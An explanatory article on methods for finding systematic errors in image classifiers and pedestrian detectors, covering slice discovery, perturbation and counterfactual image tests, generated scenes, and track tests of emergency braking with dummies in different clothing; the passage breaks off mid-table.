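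$$\frac{e_C \, p_{\neg C} - e_{\neg C}\,(1 - p_C)}{p_C + p_{\neg C} - 1}$$

In the BDD100k driving images, 81% of the "bright" tags and 76% of the "dark" tags were correct. If a detector missed 12% of the people tagged "bright" and 5% of those tagged "dark", its miss rate for people in bright clothing would be about 14% after correcting for the wrong tags.

The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true, as one would expect, since a blurred figure can be difficult for both. On the portraits of women in hats, the true error was 69%. The search estimated it at 38% without the correction and 61% with it.

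CLIP's recall for bright clothing was much lower than its precision. It tagged about 30% of the people in bright clothes in BDD100k, 23% in another street dataset and 66% in a railway dataset. In the railway images, it also tagged just over half of the construction workers. At the BDD100k rate, it would tag about six of the 20 people in yellow as "bright", along with people in white, orange and red.

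*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), designed for detectors, combines an embedding search with written explanations. An embedding of the whole street scene captures little about one pedestrian, so VISLIX embeds the region inside the box and a region twice that size, then joins the two embeddings. It clusters the misses and false alarms, discards isolated ones as noise, and adds nearby correct detections to each cluster to estimate how often the detector fails there.

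To produce the explanations, a vision-language model answers fixed questions about each error, such as what the weather is and whether something blocks the view. A language model generates up to ten follow-up questions and summarises the answers, first for each error and then for the slice. Engineers can also type in a cause they suspect. One expert searched a car detector's errors for snow and got a slice with 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars, where the detector found only 27% of the cars.

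That figure implies about three correct detections, so it rests on 16 cases. The slice also started from errors and included correct detections only if they lay close by, which tends to make any slice built this way look bad. The result was a good reason to collect more pictures of cars in snow, but it does not measure how well the detector handles them.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with hypotheses. A language model lists conditions that might cause trouble, such as "bicycle at night", and further hypotheses come from descriptions of the actual images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis, using the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no". The method keeps a hypothesis if the detector's error rate rises with the score.

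This last step filters out plausible ideas that the data don't support. "Very distant cars" was rejected because the errors showed no consistent trend. The method could represent "cars occluded severely by trees" but had too few examples to test it, which can happen with rare conditions.

*DEXTER* (2025) searches for the words that most strongly activate a class in the classifier, then uses CLIP to find matching images. It needs no training data, so it suits outsiders who have only the finished model.

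### How well the searches recover known slices

To score a search, researchers plant failing slices or use datasets in which they already know of some. The usual measure is Precision@10. For each known slice $S_i$, it takes the discovered slice $\hat{S}_j$ that matches best and counts how many of its ten most typical members belong to $S_i$. For $m$ known slices,

$$\text{Precision@10} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \frac{|\,\text{top ten of } \hat{S}_j \cap S_i\,|}{10}$$

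This measure is lenient because it ignores all members after the tenth, and a search that returns more slices has more chances of a match. It also does not penalise the useless slices that an engineer would have to look through.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared several searches on the same models in *CB-SLICE*. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which predict recognisable concepts, such as the size of a bird, and then derive the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the wrong predictions and groups the errors by the model's scores for those concepts. Its explanations therefore refer to concepts the model used, but developers need concept labels and a concept bottleneck model.

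The table gives Precision@10 for concept models trained in two separate stages. The tests used birds on the wrong background, portraits with unusual combinations of sex and hair colour or makeup, cats outdoors and dogs indoors, and pairs of digits with a planted colour cue and a planted shortage of examples. GEORGE clusters embeddings within each class, and HiBug2 searches combinations of tags from a vision-language model.

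| Method | Birds | Portraits | Cats and dogs | Digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Plain clustering | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Domino scored 0.72 on birds, but on average only 17% of all the images in its matching slices belonged to the known slices, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE. Part of CB-SLICE's advantage comes from its design, since it groups only errors, while Domino also sorts the images that the model got right.

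Scores for the same method also vary widely between papers. Zhang and colleagues list a perfect 1.00 for Domino on the same bird photographs, where Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 on an ordinary network. The gap probably comes from the data used for the search. Birds on the wrong background are not rare in the official validation set. Konforti and colleagues drew a new validation set from the training data, where such birds are rare. If this explains the gap, many of the high scores from before 2025 are weak evidence that a method can find rare slices.

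The known slices may not be the correct targets for a search either. In Konforti and colleagues' tests, the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not determine which ones failed. In one slice that CB-SLICE found, the model had wrongly predicted that the landbirds were medium-sized, and 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds. A search that returned exactly these birds would have identified the failure more precisely than the planted slice did.

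For detectors, Zhang and colleagues built a test from more than 12,000 images. Three researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 42 failing slices, half of them for detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to those slices. GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73 for detection, against 0.63 for HiBug2. GH-ESD returned 102 slices, and a language model judged 74% of them relevant to a known slice. HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices, far too many for anyone to inspect, and 36% were judged relevant.

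The test is easier than real use because the researchers replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer, so the search never had to separate a systematic failure from scattered mistakes. The slices also came from errors that people had noticed and could describe. Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge reached 0.62 on their own, while those from the images reached only 0.21. These results are encouraging for familiar difficulties, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person, but they are weaker evidence that the search can find failures nobody expects.

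### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

Medical imaging provides a better example of a search that led to an explanation. Several studies had found that chest X-ray classifiers performed differently for men and women, even when the training data had equal numbers of both. Researchers had tested whether breast shadows caused the difference and rejected the idea.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used their own search method to examine pneumothorax classifiers. They compressed the classifier's embeddings with an extra trained layer, then fitted separate mixture models to patients with and without the condition. They ranked the resulting slices by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (1 or 0).

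Among patients with a pneumothorax, chest drains were less common than average in the worst slice and more common in the best, which matched the audit by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. The new step was to compare how often men and women had drains. In one dataset, 49.5% of men with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. In the other, CheXpert, the rates were almost equal among patients with the condition, but 23.0% of men without it had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women.

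A classifier that relies on drains will therefore make different mistakes for men and women without using their sex. In CheXpert, it should raise more false alarms for men. Olesen and colleagues tested this by balancing the test set so that male and female patients had drains at the same rate. The performance gap between the sexes was significant at the natural rates (p < 0.001) but not after balancing (p > 0.1).

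This is good evidence that drains explain much of the gap in CheXpert. It doesn't show that the gap is zero, because a test can miss a small difference, and the best and worst slices also differed in the patients' other illnesses. Some of the drain labels also came from people without medical training. Even so, balancing the number of men and women in the training data would not remove this gap, but reducing the model's dependence on drains might.

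The same search suggested a new cue for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The researchers noticed cables from heart monitors when they looked at the best and worst slices of patients with and without the condition. To check, they labelled 100 images from each of the four slices instead of a whole dataset. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the worst slice and 10% of the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% of the worst and 99% of the best. This is the pattern one would expect if the classifier took cables as a sign of disease. But the researchers did not repeat the balancing test for cables, so the link to the sex gap remains a hypothesis.

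Bissoto and colleagues tested whether automatically discovered groups reveal larger performance gaps than groups based on the usual patient records. They added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and treated one as known and the other as hidden. Grouping the images by the known mark missed the larger gap caused by the hidden one, but their version of Domino found it. On unaltered X-rays, Domino found groups in which a classifier for enlarged hearts was less than 60% accurate, compared with around 90% for most groups. Groups based on age, sex and other records showed no such drop in accuracy.

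Their most extreme result, from a skin cancer dataset, was a group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones on which the classifier's accuracy was 5%. Nearly all the errors must therefore be harmless lesions that the classifier called malignant. The researchers had set γ to 50 for these images, which gives the predictions a very large influence on the grouping. The group may be little more than a collection of false positives, although the groups discovered in this dataset generally matched visible features such as the colour and size of the lesions.

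### Whether people can use the slices

Olesen and colleagues still had to look at the images to recognise the cables. Much of the criticism of slice discovery concerns this step, which Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues studied with users in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). Yan and colleagues cite that study for the finding that experts may explain slices inconsistently or with bias, and for the point that existing methods run once and give people no way to test their own ideas.

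In the same year, Plumb and colleagues, who study what they call blind spots in image classifiers, pointed out that researchers had paid little attention to how searches compress an embedding before clustering it, according to Olesen and colleagues. If compression removes a property, clustering can't find a slice defined by it, however good the clustering is.

In Gannamaneni and colleagues' comparison on celebrity portraits, two embedding searches found slices with high error rates but did not explain them well. Domino's top slice had an error rate of 62%, but it contained 11,726 images and 64% of all the classifier's misses, and its descriptions were too general to say what the images had in common. Spotlight's top slice was smaller and had an error rate of 92%, but it came without a description, and the researchers could not tell by inspection what set it apart. Neither slice overlapped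 much with the known failures on people in hats. Measuring this overlap favours a search over listed attributes, because the reference slices came from the same list. The embedding searches may have found real weaknesses that the list did not cover.

VISLIX addresses the user study's findings by writing explanations and letting engineers edit or create slices. Six specialists in driver assistance and automated driving, none of whom had used it before, each explored it for half an hour. One noticed a dense cluster of errors that the algorithm had not marked as a slice. It contained people with horses, and the detector's precision there was only 0.32. The specialists mostly liked the system, but two found the explanations superficial. Some explanations were also wrong. For one slice of a dog detector, the language model attributed the errors to towels and pillows being mistaken for parts of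 a dog, but the more likely cause was that they hid part of the animal.

The study leaves Johnson and colleagues' question open. It had no comparison group and no planted failures, so it could not show whether the specialists' explanations were correct, or whether the specialists would have done as well with a random selection of errors. Retraining gave some indirect evidence that the slices were useful. After one more pass through training images chosen to resemble eight slices, the person detector's average precision rose from 75.4% to about 78.5%, while a further pass through the original images lowered it to 72.7%. A slice can therefore help choose training data even if nobody has explained it correctly.

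Konforti and colleagues argue that an explanation should come from the model under test, because an outside language model can add its own errors and biases. For example, Domino gave the keyword "man" for a slice of misclassified women. GH-ESD treats each explanation as a hypothesis and discards it if the model's errors don't fit it. The balancing test by Olesen and colleagues went further than either approach, since it changed the suspected cause and measured the effect on the gap.

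### A yellow coat under the spotlight

The invented test set can illustrate how an embedding search would handle the yellow-clothing failure. Each of the 10,000 pedestrians has a loss, which is 1 if the detector missed them and 0 otherwise, and an embedding of the region inside the annotators' box. d'Eon and colleagues settled on a spotlight of 2% for images, which here means a total weight of 200. For simplicity, this example gives everyone inside the spotlight full weight.

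In the best case, the 20 people in yellow lie close together. A spotlight centred on them must also include 180 neighbours, and it contains about 14 misses, a rate of 7%, or six times the average. The search may first find another region with more misses, such as distant people at night, but it can continue to a second and third spotlight. An engineer who looked at the images nearest the centre would see a series of people in yellow coats.

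If the same spotlight contained five people in yellow, three of whom were missed, it would contain about five misses in total, or 2.5%. If the data held fifty separate regions of 200 ordinary pedestrians, two or three would have at least as many misses by chance. Shrinking the spotlight does not solve this, because at 0.1% of the data it could select any ten misses that happened to lie near each other. D'Eon and colleagues also found that spotlights at the small end of their range were too selective to show a common theme.

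Other searches exclude slices below a minimum size. Gannamaneni and colleagues used SliceLine's default minimum of 1% of the data, or 100 pedestrians in this test set, so their search would discard the slice of 20 people in yellow before scoring it. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also sets a minimum size to keep the search manageable. Engineers can lower these limits, but they will get more false alarms.

The embedding may also fail to keep people in yellow together. If it doesn't encode colour, it scatters the 20 people by posture, distance and background, so an average group of 200 contains fewer than one of them and no region stands out. Whether this happens could depend on why the detector fails. A detector that has learned to associate yellow with signs must represent the colour somehow, and may place all the yellow coats near signs, whereas one trained on too few yellow coats might place them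 almost anywhere.

A CLIP embedding doesn't depend on the detector, but it has a similar weakness. According to Olesen and colleagues' summary of the methods, Domino compresses each image's embedding to 128 numbers, keeping the directions in which the images vary most. A colour that 0.2% of people wear contributes very little to that variation.

If the test drives avoided roadworks and rain, the data may include nobody wearing yellow. An embedding search would then have no such errors to group, and an attribute search would have no examples in that category. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistical analysis may not reveal failures that are under-represented in the data. A language model could still suggest "pedestrian in a yellow coat" from general knowledge as a case to check, but engineers would have to record such people or generate the images to test it.

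## Tests that alter or generate images

The slice searches described so far depend on knowing which pedestrians the detector missed, so somebody has to label the images first. A perturbation test doesn't require labels. Engineers run the detector on an image and on a slightly altered copy, then compare the two outputs. A light blur doesn't remove a person from the image, so if the detection disappears after the blur, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

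### Hologram

Koopman's company, Edge Case Research, conceived a testing tool called Hologram in 2018, which also powers Ansys's SCADE Vision. Hologram runs raw footage through the detector, runs it again with the frames blurred or sharpened too slightly to trouble a human viewer, and compares the results frame by frame. Small differences are normal, but a large one marks a "weak detection", a likely sign that the detector will miss such an object elsewhere.

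An analyst looks at the marked frames and tags each with a suspected triggering condition, such as glare or low contrast. If the detection of stop signs keeps weakening in front of leafy trees, the analyst can search the unlabelled footage for more signs in front of trees and test those.

A weak detection can point to a lack of similar examples in the training data. If training included thousands of grey coats in varying light and focus, some of them looked much like the blurred copy, and the network learned to give those high scores too. With almost no yellow coats in training, the network's output for them is poorly constrained, and a small change to the pixels can move the score a long way. The score may also start close to the threshold, so that even a small drop makes the detector miss the person. Small or dim figures produce weak detections as well, so a weak detection is a reason to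 inspect the image but doesn't establish the cause.

An analyst could discover the yellow-clothing cue this way without suspecting it beforehand. In the earlier example of 10,000 pedestrians, 20 wear yellow. If the tool marks half of those 20 and 2% of the others, the analyst gets about 210 people to review, including 10 in yellow. People in yellow then make up about 5% of those marked, compared with 0.2% of all pedestrians. The analyst still has to notice the yellow clothing among 200 other cases, but a developer can process far more footage than it could afford to label, so the pattern has more chances to repeat.

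Hologram works only if the detector finds the person at least once. If the detector has learned to associate yellow with signs and confidently misses a worker in both runs, the outputs agree and Hologram marks nothing. It may still flag the worker if the detector finds them in later frames, as the car gets closer. Hologram should therefore be better at exposing a lack of training examples than a strong wrong association.

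Ansys, which sells the product, claims that it finds problem detections 30 times faster than manual analysis, but does not describe the test behind this figure or estimate how many failures the tool misses. In its magazine, Ansys uses the yellow vest case to explain why such a tool is needed, but does not say that Hologram found it.

### Person detectors under blur and haze

The closest published evidence comes from *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018), in which Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues added blur, haze and other common defects to images and tested several person detectors on them. Both founders of Edge Case Research co-wrote the paper.

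The simplest way to add haze is to blend every pixel with one haze colour, as in *DeepCert* (2021), a method for testing image classifiers. If $x$ is the original pixel, $C$ the haze colour and ε the density of the haze, the new pixel is

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C$$

Suppose a coat has a brightness of 0.3 and the wall behind it 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). White haze with ε = 0.5 changes these to 0.65 and 0.75, which halves the contrast between them. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

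Haze hides distant objects more than near ones, and the blur from an unfocused lens also depends on distance. To simulate both effects more realistically, Pezzementi and colleagues estimated distances from pairs of images taken by two cameras. They found that barely perceptible changes sometimes made performance drop catastrophically. Tests that ignored distance sometimes predicted how well a detector would perform under the more realistic effects, which is useful because much footage comes from a single camera.

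Pezzementi and colleagues showed the images on which moderate blur and haze did the most damage to one detector, MS-CNN. To detect the person again, an engineer would have to lower the confidence threshold enough to raise the number of false alarms per image by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. If the original threshold had allowed one false alarm in 10,000 images, the new one would allow between one in ten images and ten in every image. These were the worst examples, so they show how severe the effect can be but not how often it happens.

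### Other alterations, and a stop sign in bad weather

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image alteration from earlier research and kept 32, rejecting those that made a scene invalid, such as turning the road upside down or repainting it in an artistic style. They applied these 32 at five strengths, stopping just before they could no longer understand the scene.

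The tests covered two systems. SegFormer assigns a class such as "road" to every pixel, and its score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes. DAVE-2 controls steering and speed, and drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The table gives selected results, averaged over the five strengths.

| Alteration | SegFormer overlap | DAVE-2 success, Udacity | DAVE-2 success, Donkey Car |
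|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Greyscale | 0.66 | 66% | 88% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to clothing. Removing colour left SegFormer's average score unchanged, but false colour, which swaps, inverts or averages the colour channels, reduced its overlap by about a quarter. Wrong colours may therefore harm a network that performs well without any colour. However, inverting a channel also changes brightness, so colour may not fully explain the drop.

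The two simulators often gave different results. With false colour, DAVE-2 completed 24% of its drives in one and 82% in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues say this is probably because the simulators model a car's movement differently. A failure rate measured in one simulator is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, let alone on a street.

Further training on altered images raised SegFormer's overlap in simulated rain from 0.385 to 0.650. Its overlap in normal weather also rose, from 0.663 to 0.718, so some of the gain may have come from the extra scenes rather than the alterations. The study did not train a comparison network on unaltered versions of the same scenes.

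The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a different approach and varied the scene itself. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. They wanted to know whether five general-purpose detectors would recognise the sign while the car could still stop. With speed $s$ in kilometres per hour, reaction time $r$ in seconds and road friction $f$, the car needs

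$$\text{stopping distance} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

With a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$) and 51 metres on wet asphalt ($f = 0.25$). The detectors passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign.

The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 used harsher weather and more objects. Fog and a low sun did the most harm, but obstruction alone could also keep confidence low. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance covering part of the sign, average confidence was near zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres.

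Vassilev and colleagues also made two drives on a real road, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 miles per hour, confidence rose above 0.75, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 metres away, and recovered shortly before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 miles per hour, confidence was still near zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres. Both drives fit the simulations, but they are too few to confirm any of the simulated distances.

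The pass mark was strict because if one detector misses the sign completely, the other four must average 0.94 to pass. But it was lenient in rain, because the researchers used the dry-road stopping distance even though a car needs more room on a wet road. They describe selected cases and don't give an overall failure rate, so the study is better evidence of which conditions cause failures than of how often failures happen.

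The researchers treated disagreement among the detectors as a warning. On the faster drive there was no warning, because all five detectors missed the sign and so agreed almost perfectly. Comparing models can therefore miss an error they share, just as comparing two runs of one model can.

### Changing only the coat

One NIST scenario used a stop sign with altered colour, contrast and texture. Average confidence fell as low as 0.15 in clear weather, but this doesn't show whether colour was responsible, because all three properties changed together. A counterfactual image changes one property and keeps the rest the same. To test the effect of clothing colour, for example, an engineer outlines a pedestrian's jacket and changes the colour inside the outline, leaving the folds, the posture and the street as they were.

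If $s(x)$ is the detector's confidence that the person in image $x$ is a pedestrian, the effect of yellow on pedestrian $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = s(x_i^{\text{yellow}}) - s(x_i^{\text{grey}})$$

Counterfactual pairs remove the main difficulty in comparing different people. People who wear yellow are often at roadworks, where they bend down or stand behind cones, and any of this could make them harder to detect. Both images in a counterfactual pair show the same person in the same posture and place, so none of these factors can explain a difference in score.

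The next table gives invented scores for five pedestrians, each shown in three coat colours. Purple is included as a comparison because it is about as rare on coats as yellow.

| Pedestrian | Grey | Purple | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, near | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Crossing, far | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| On the pavement | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| At roadworks, bending | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
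| At roadworks, behind a cone | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| **Average** | **0.67** | **0.65** | **0.44** |

Suppose that in the original photographs the two people at roadworks wore yellow coats and the other three people wore grey. The workers' average score was 0.26 and the others' was 0.80, a gap of 0.54. Recolouring the workers' coats grey raises their average to 0.49, so yellow accounts for less than half of the gap. The remaining 0.31 comes from posture, the cone and anything else that differs at roadworks. An audit that compared only the original photographs might attribute the whole gap to yellow.

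Yellow still lowers every score, by 0.20 to 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses three of the five people in yellow but only one in grey. Purple lowers the average by just 0.02, which suggests that the cause is a wrong association with yellow rather than a lack of unusual coats in training.

Pairs also make small samples more informative. The grey scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 from person to person, but the changes from grey to yellow have a standard deviation of only 0.02. Five pairs are therefore enough to show the effect clearly here, although real detectors would probably give noisier results.

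Recolouring a jacket can change the score for reasons other than hue. Yellow is usually brighter than grey, so a yellow jacket may score lower because it blends into a bright background. Adding a white or pale grey version would test for this. The edit may also leave an unnatural edge around the jacket. To measure the effect of editing alone, an engineer can recolour a grey jacket in nearly the same grey and see whether the score changes.

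### Generating rare combinations

Recolouring requires a suitable photograph to start from, but an image generator can produce combinations of attributes that no test car has recorded. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. Its method, PromptAttack, lists values for several attributes and generates images for combinations of them.

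Image generators reliably produce rare combinations of attributes only when the prompt names them. When researchers prompted a generator 40,000 times for "an image of a car", the rarest of 100 combinations of colour, background and body type made up fewer than one in 10,000 images. When they named the combination in the prompt, about 89% of the images matched it, as measured with CLIP.

The researchers' main test measured how well classifiers recognise minivans. Five attributes (viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background) gave 18,720 possible combinations. The researchers generated 16 images for each of 1,230 combinations, chosen so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once. This cut the number of images from about 300,000 to about 20,000, but the test could miss a failure that depends on the exact values of four or five attributes.

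The search found that some classifiers mistook a small orange minivan, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, for a snowplow. One of them, ViT-B/16, made this mistake on 300 of 1,000 images. Changing any one of the attributes alone did not mislead it, so a search that varied one attribute at a time would have missed the mistake. Metzen and colleagues suggest that it happens because snowplows are more often orange and surrounded by snow than minivans are, and because the rear view hides the lack of a plow.

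Generating an image from a written description gives little control over an object's exact size, position or angle, which strongly affect detectors. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) used several models in sequence. One cuts a car out of a photograph, others recolour and rotate it, and the last paints a street or landscape around it.

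This pipeline can change a car's colour while keeping its shape, size and angle. The detector RetinaNet2 labelled a small orange car on a rainy lawn as a truck or a bus in all 16 versions of the background. When the car was black, it gave the correct label. This is close to a counterfactual test, but the pipeline's last model generated each background from a description that included the car's colour, so the surroundings may have changed slightly too.

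Other failures were just as narrow. FCOS, another detector, labelled a purple car as a suitcase in all 16 versions, and turning the car by ten degrees corrected the label in every one. Different detectors also failed on different images. RetinaNet2 labelled a yellow sports car on a plain grey background as a motorcycle every time, while a third detector, FasterRCNN2, made no errors.

*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) extended this approach to scenes with more than one car. It generated 1,200 scenes and controlled each car's position, angle, type, colour and size, as well as the road and the background. YOLOv5x6 led on standard measures but did worse than two other detectors on the failures found in scenes with two cars. Both detector studies tested car detection, so neither measures how clothing affects pedestrian detection.

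### Failures that come from the synthesis

The main objection to all these tests is that a detector may fail on a synthetic image because of how the image was made. A generator prompted for an orange minivan in snow might produce something that looks like a snowplow, and a classifier that labels it "snowplow" would then be right. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably recognise such cases unless a person checks the images. Even a convincing image may contain faint textures that no camera produces and that cause errors in a particular network.

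Metzen's and Boreiko's teams both generate many versions of each combination, so one badly drawn image can't decide the result. They also run other models on the same images. FasterRCNN2 recognised every orange car, which is good evidence that the pictures show cars. It is weaker evidence that RetinaNet2 would fail on a photograph, because the two detectors may respond differently to the generator's textures. The correct answers for the black car reduce this concern, since any texture common to all the generated images was present in the black car images too. Neither check would detect an artefact that appears only with orange paint.

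Real photographs provide a stronger test than generated images. Metzen and colleagues selected 16 photographs of orange minivans in snow from a large web collection. The classifiers they tested mistook between 6 and 8 of these for snowplows, so the failure was not just a product of the image generator. ConvNeXt-B misread only 1% of the generated images but 6 of the 16 photographs. Sixteen hand-picked photographs can't give a precise rate, but the gap is large enough to suggest that generated images can make a model look safer than it is. NIST's simulator could have the same effect, because its simulated cameras produce clear images at high speed, when real ones would blur.

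Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, relied on real photographs for their main evidence. They looked for features that make an ImageNet classifier name an object that isn't there. They split the classifier's score for each class into a constant and a sum of contributions, each corresponding to one way the training images of that class vary. For hummingbirds, one contribution mostly reflected bird feeders, which were visible in about 15% of the training images.

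To show what a contribution responds to, the researchers adjusted a plain grey image to make that contribution as large as possible. A person then compared the result with the training images that scored highest on the same contribution. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours and, after a second person checked the results, yielded 322 harmful features in 230 classes.

The generated images only suggested what to look for, so Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed features by searching for real photographs that contained them without the object. Four classifiers labelled bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. The researchers collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features and measured each classifier's AUC for ranking real examples of the class above them. A classifier that ignored the features would score close to 1.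 Average scores ranged from 0.63 to about 0.94, and models trained on larger collections usually did better. Because the researchers chose photographs that already fooled at least two of four classifiers, the scores exaggerate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary pictures.

The same split offers a repair without retraining. If $S_k$ is the set of harmful contributions for a class, the corrected score is

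$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max(\alpha_l(x),\, 0)$$

A bird feeder can then no longer raise the score for "hummingbird". This improved the average from 0.63 to 0.76 for the classifier the researchers used to find the features, and reduced its ordinary accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The best models improved much less.

For a driving system, the equivalent test would use photographs of yellow objects that are neither signs nor people, such as tarpaulins and skips. If the detector labelled many of them as signs, that would be direct evidence of a wrong association, and the test would need no synthetic images. Finding the cue would be harder than testing for it, because this method, like Domino, keeps only the directions of greatest variation and could drop a rare colour.

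If a recoloured or generated image suggests that yellow coats affect the detector, a developer can photograph volunteers in grey, purple and yellow coats at the same spot. A few dozen such sets would test this with a real camera and real fabric, but they would measure only the detector's output, not whether the car brakes in time.

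## Track tests with dressed dummies

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking relies on a detector and on software that estimates whether the detected person will be in the car's path and decides when to brake. A track test covers all of these steps together. A dummy crosses in front of an ordinary production car, the driver stays off the brake, and instruments record how much the car slows down.

Two American organisations published tests in 2025 in which they changed the dummy's clothes. Neither knew how the cars' software worked, so they could report what the cars did but not explain why.

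### Four outfits at three light levels

Kidd and Spivey (2025) give a full account of the IIHS study in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at night. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side.

The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and joints. The jacket and strips were retroreflective, which means they send light back towards its source, so they look bright to a driver behind the headlights. Strips on the joints also help drivers recognise a person, because the strips move in the pattern of somebody walking.

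The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux, and US federal guidance recommends 20. The table gives the average reduction in speed before a car using low-beam headlights reached the dummy. A value of 100% means the car avoided the dummy, and 0% means it hit the dummy without slowing.

| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
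| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The clearest comparison is between plain black clothes and the same clothes with strips, because only the strips changed. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for the dummy in black, hitting it at an average of about 4 miles per hour. With the strips added, it hit the dummy at full speed. The strips also eliminated whatever braking the Honda had done at 10 and 20 lux. On the unlit road, the Honda had not slowed even for plain black clothes, so the strips could not reduce its braking there.

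The Forester hit the dummy only once in 53 runs. That collision also happened with the strips on the dummy, after the car had slowed by more than 80%.

Reflective material did not always make the cars slow less. On the unlit road, the Mazda slowed by 53% for the jacket and 30% for black clothes, but at 20 lux it slowed by 62% for the jacket and 84% for black. The Honda never slowed for the jacket, yet it did best of all with white clothes at 10 lux. The effect depends on where the reflective material is, how well lit the road is, and which car is approaching, so a general rule such as "bright clothing confuses the sensors" doesn't fit these results.

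Kidd and Spivey also found that switching to high beams on the unlit road, with the dummy in black, raised the Honda's average from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Kidd and Spivey made at most three runs from each side and stopped early when a car had clearly succeeded or failed, so each figure with low beams is an average of about four to six runs. An average of 50% could mean either that the car always slowed by half or that it avoided the dummy half the time and otherwise did nothing. They made 167 runs in total and did not test the differences for statistical significance.

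The dummy's strips were on black cloth, whereas road workers usually wear them on fluorescent orange or yellow. Kidd and Spivey thought the brighter cloth might keep the human outline intact and so prevent the failure, but they left this for later research.

### Certified work clothing, by day and by night

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, tested such clothing later that year. For its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), engineers dressed an adult dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, certified to Class 3 of the US standard for high-visibility clothing. They compared this outfit with the dummy's ordinary, non-reflective clothes.

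The cars were a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 models of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. Each car made five runs at 25 miles per hour with the dummy in each outfit, by day and again at night with low beams and no street lighting. The driver held the speed steady until the car gave a collision warning, then released the accelerator within half a second and did nothing else. The table shows how many of the five collisions each car avoided.

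| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
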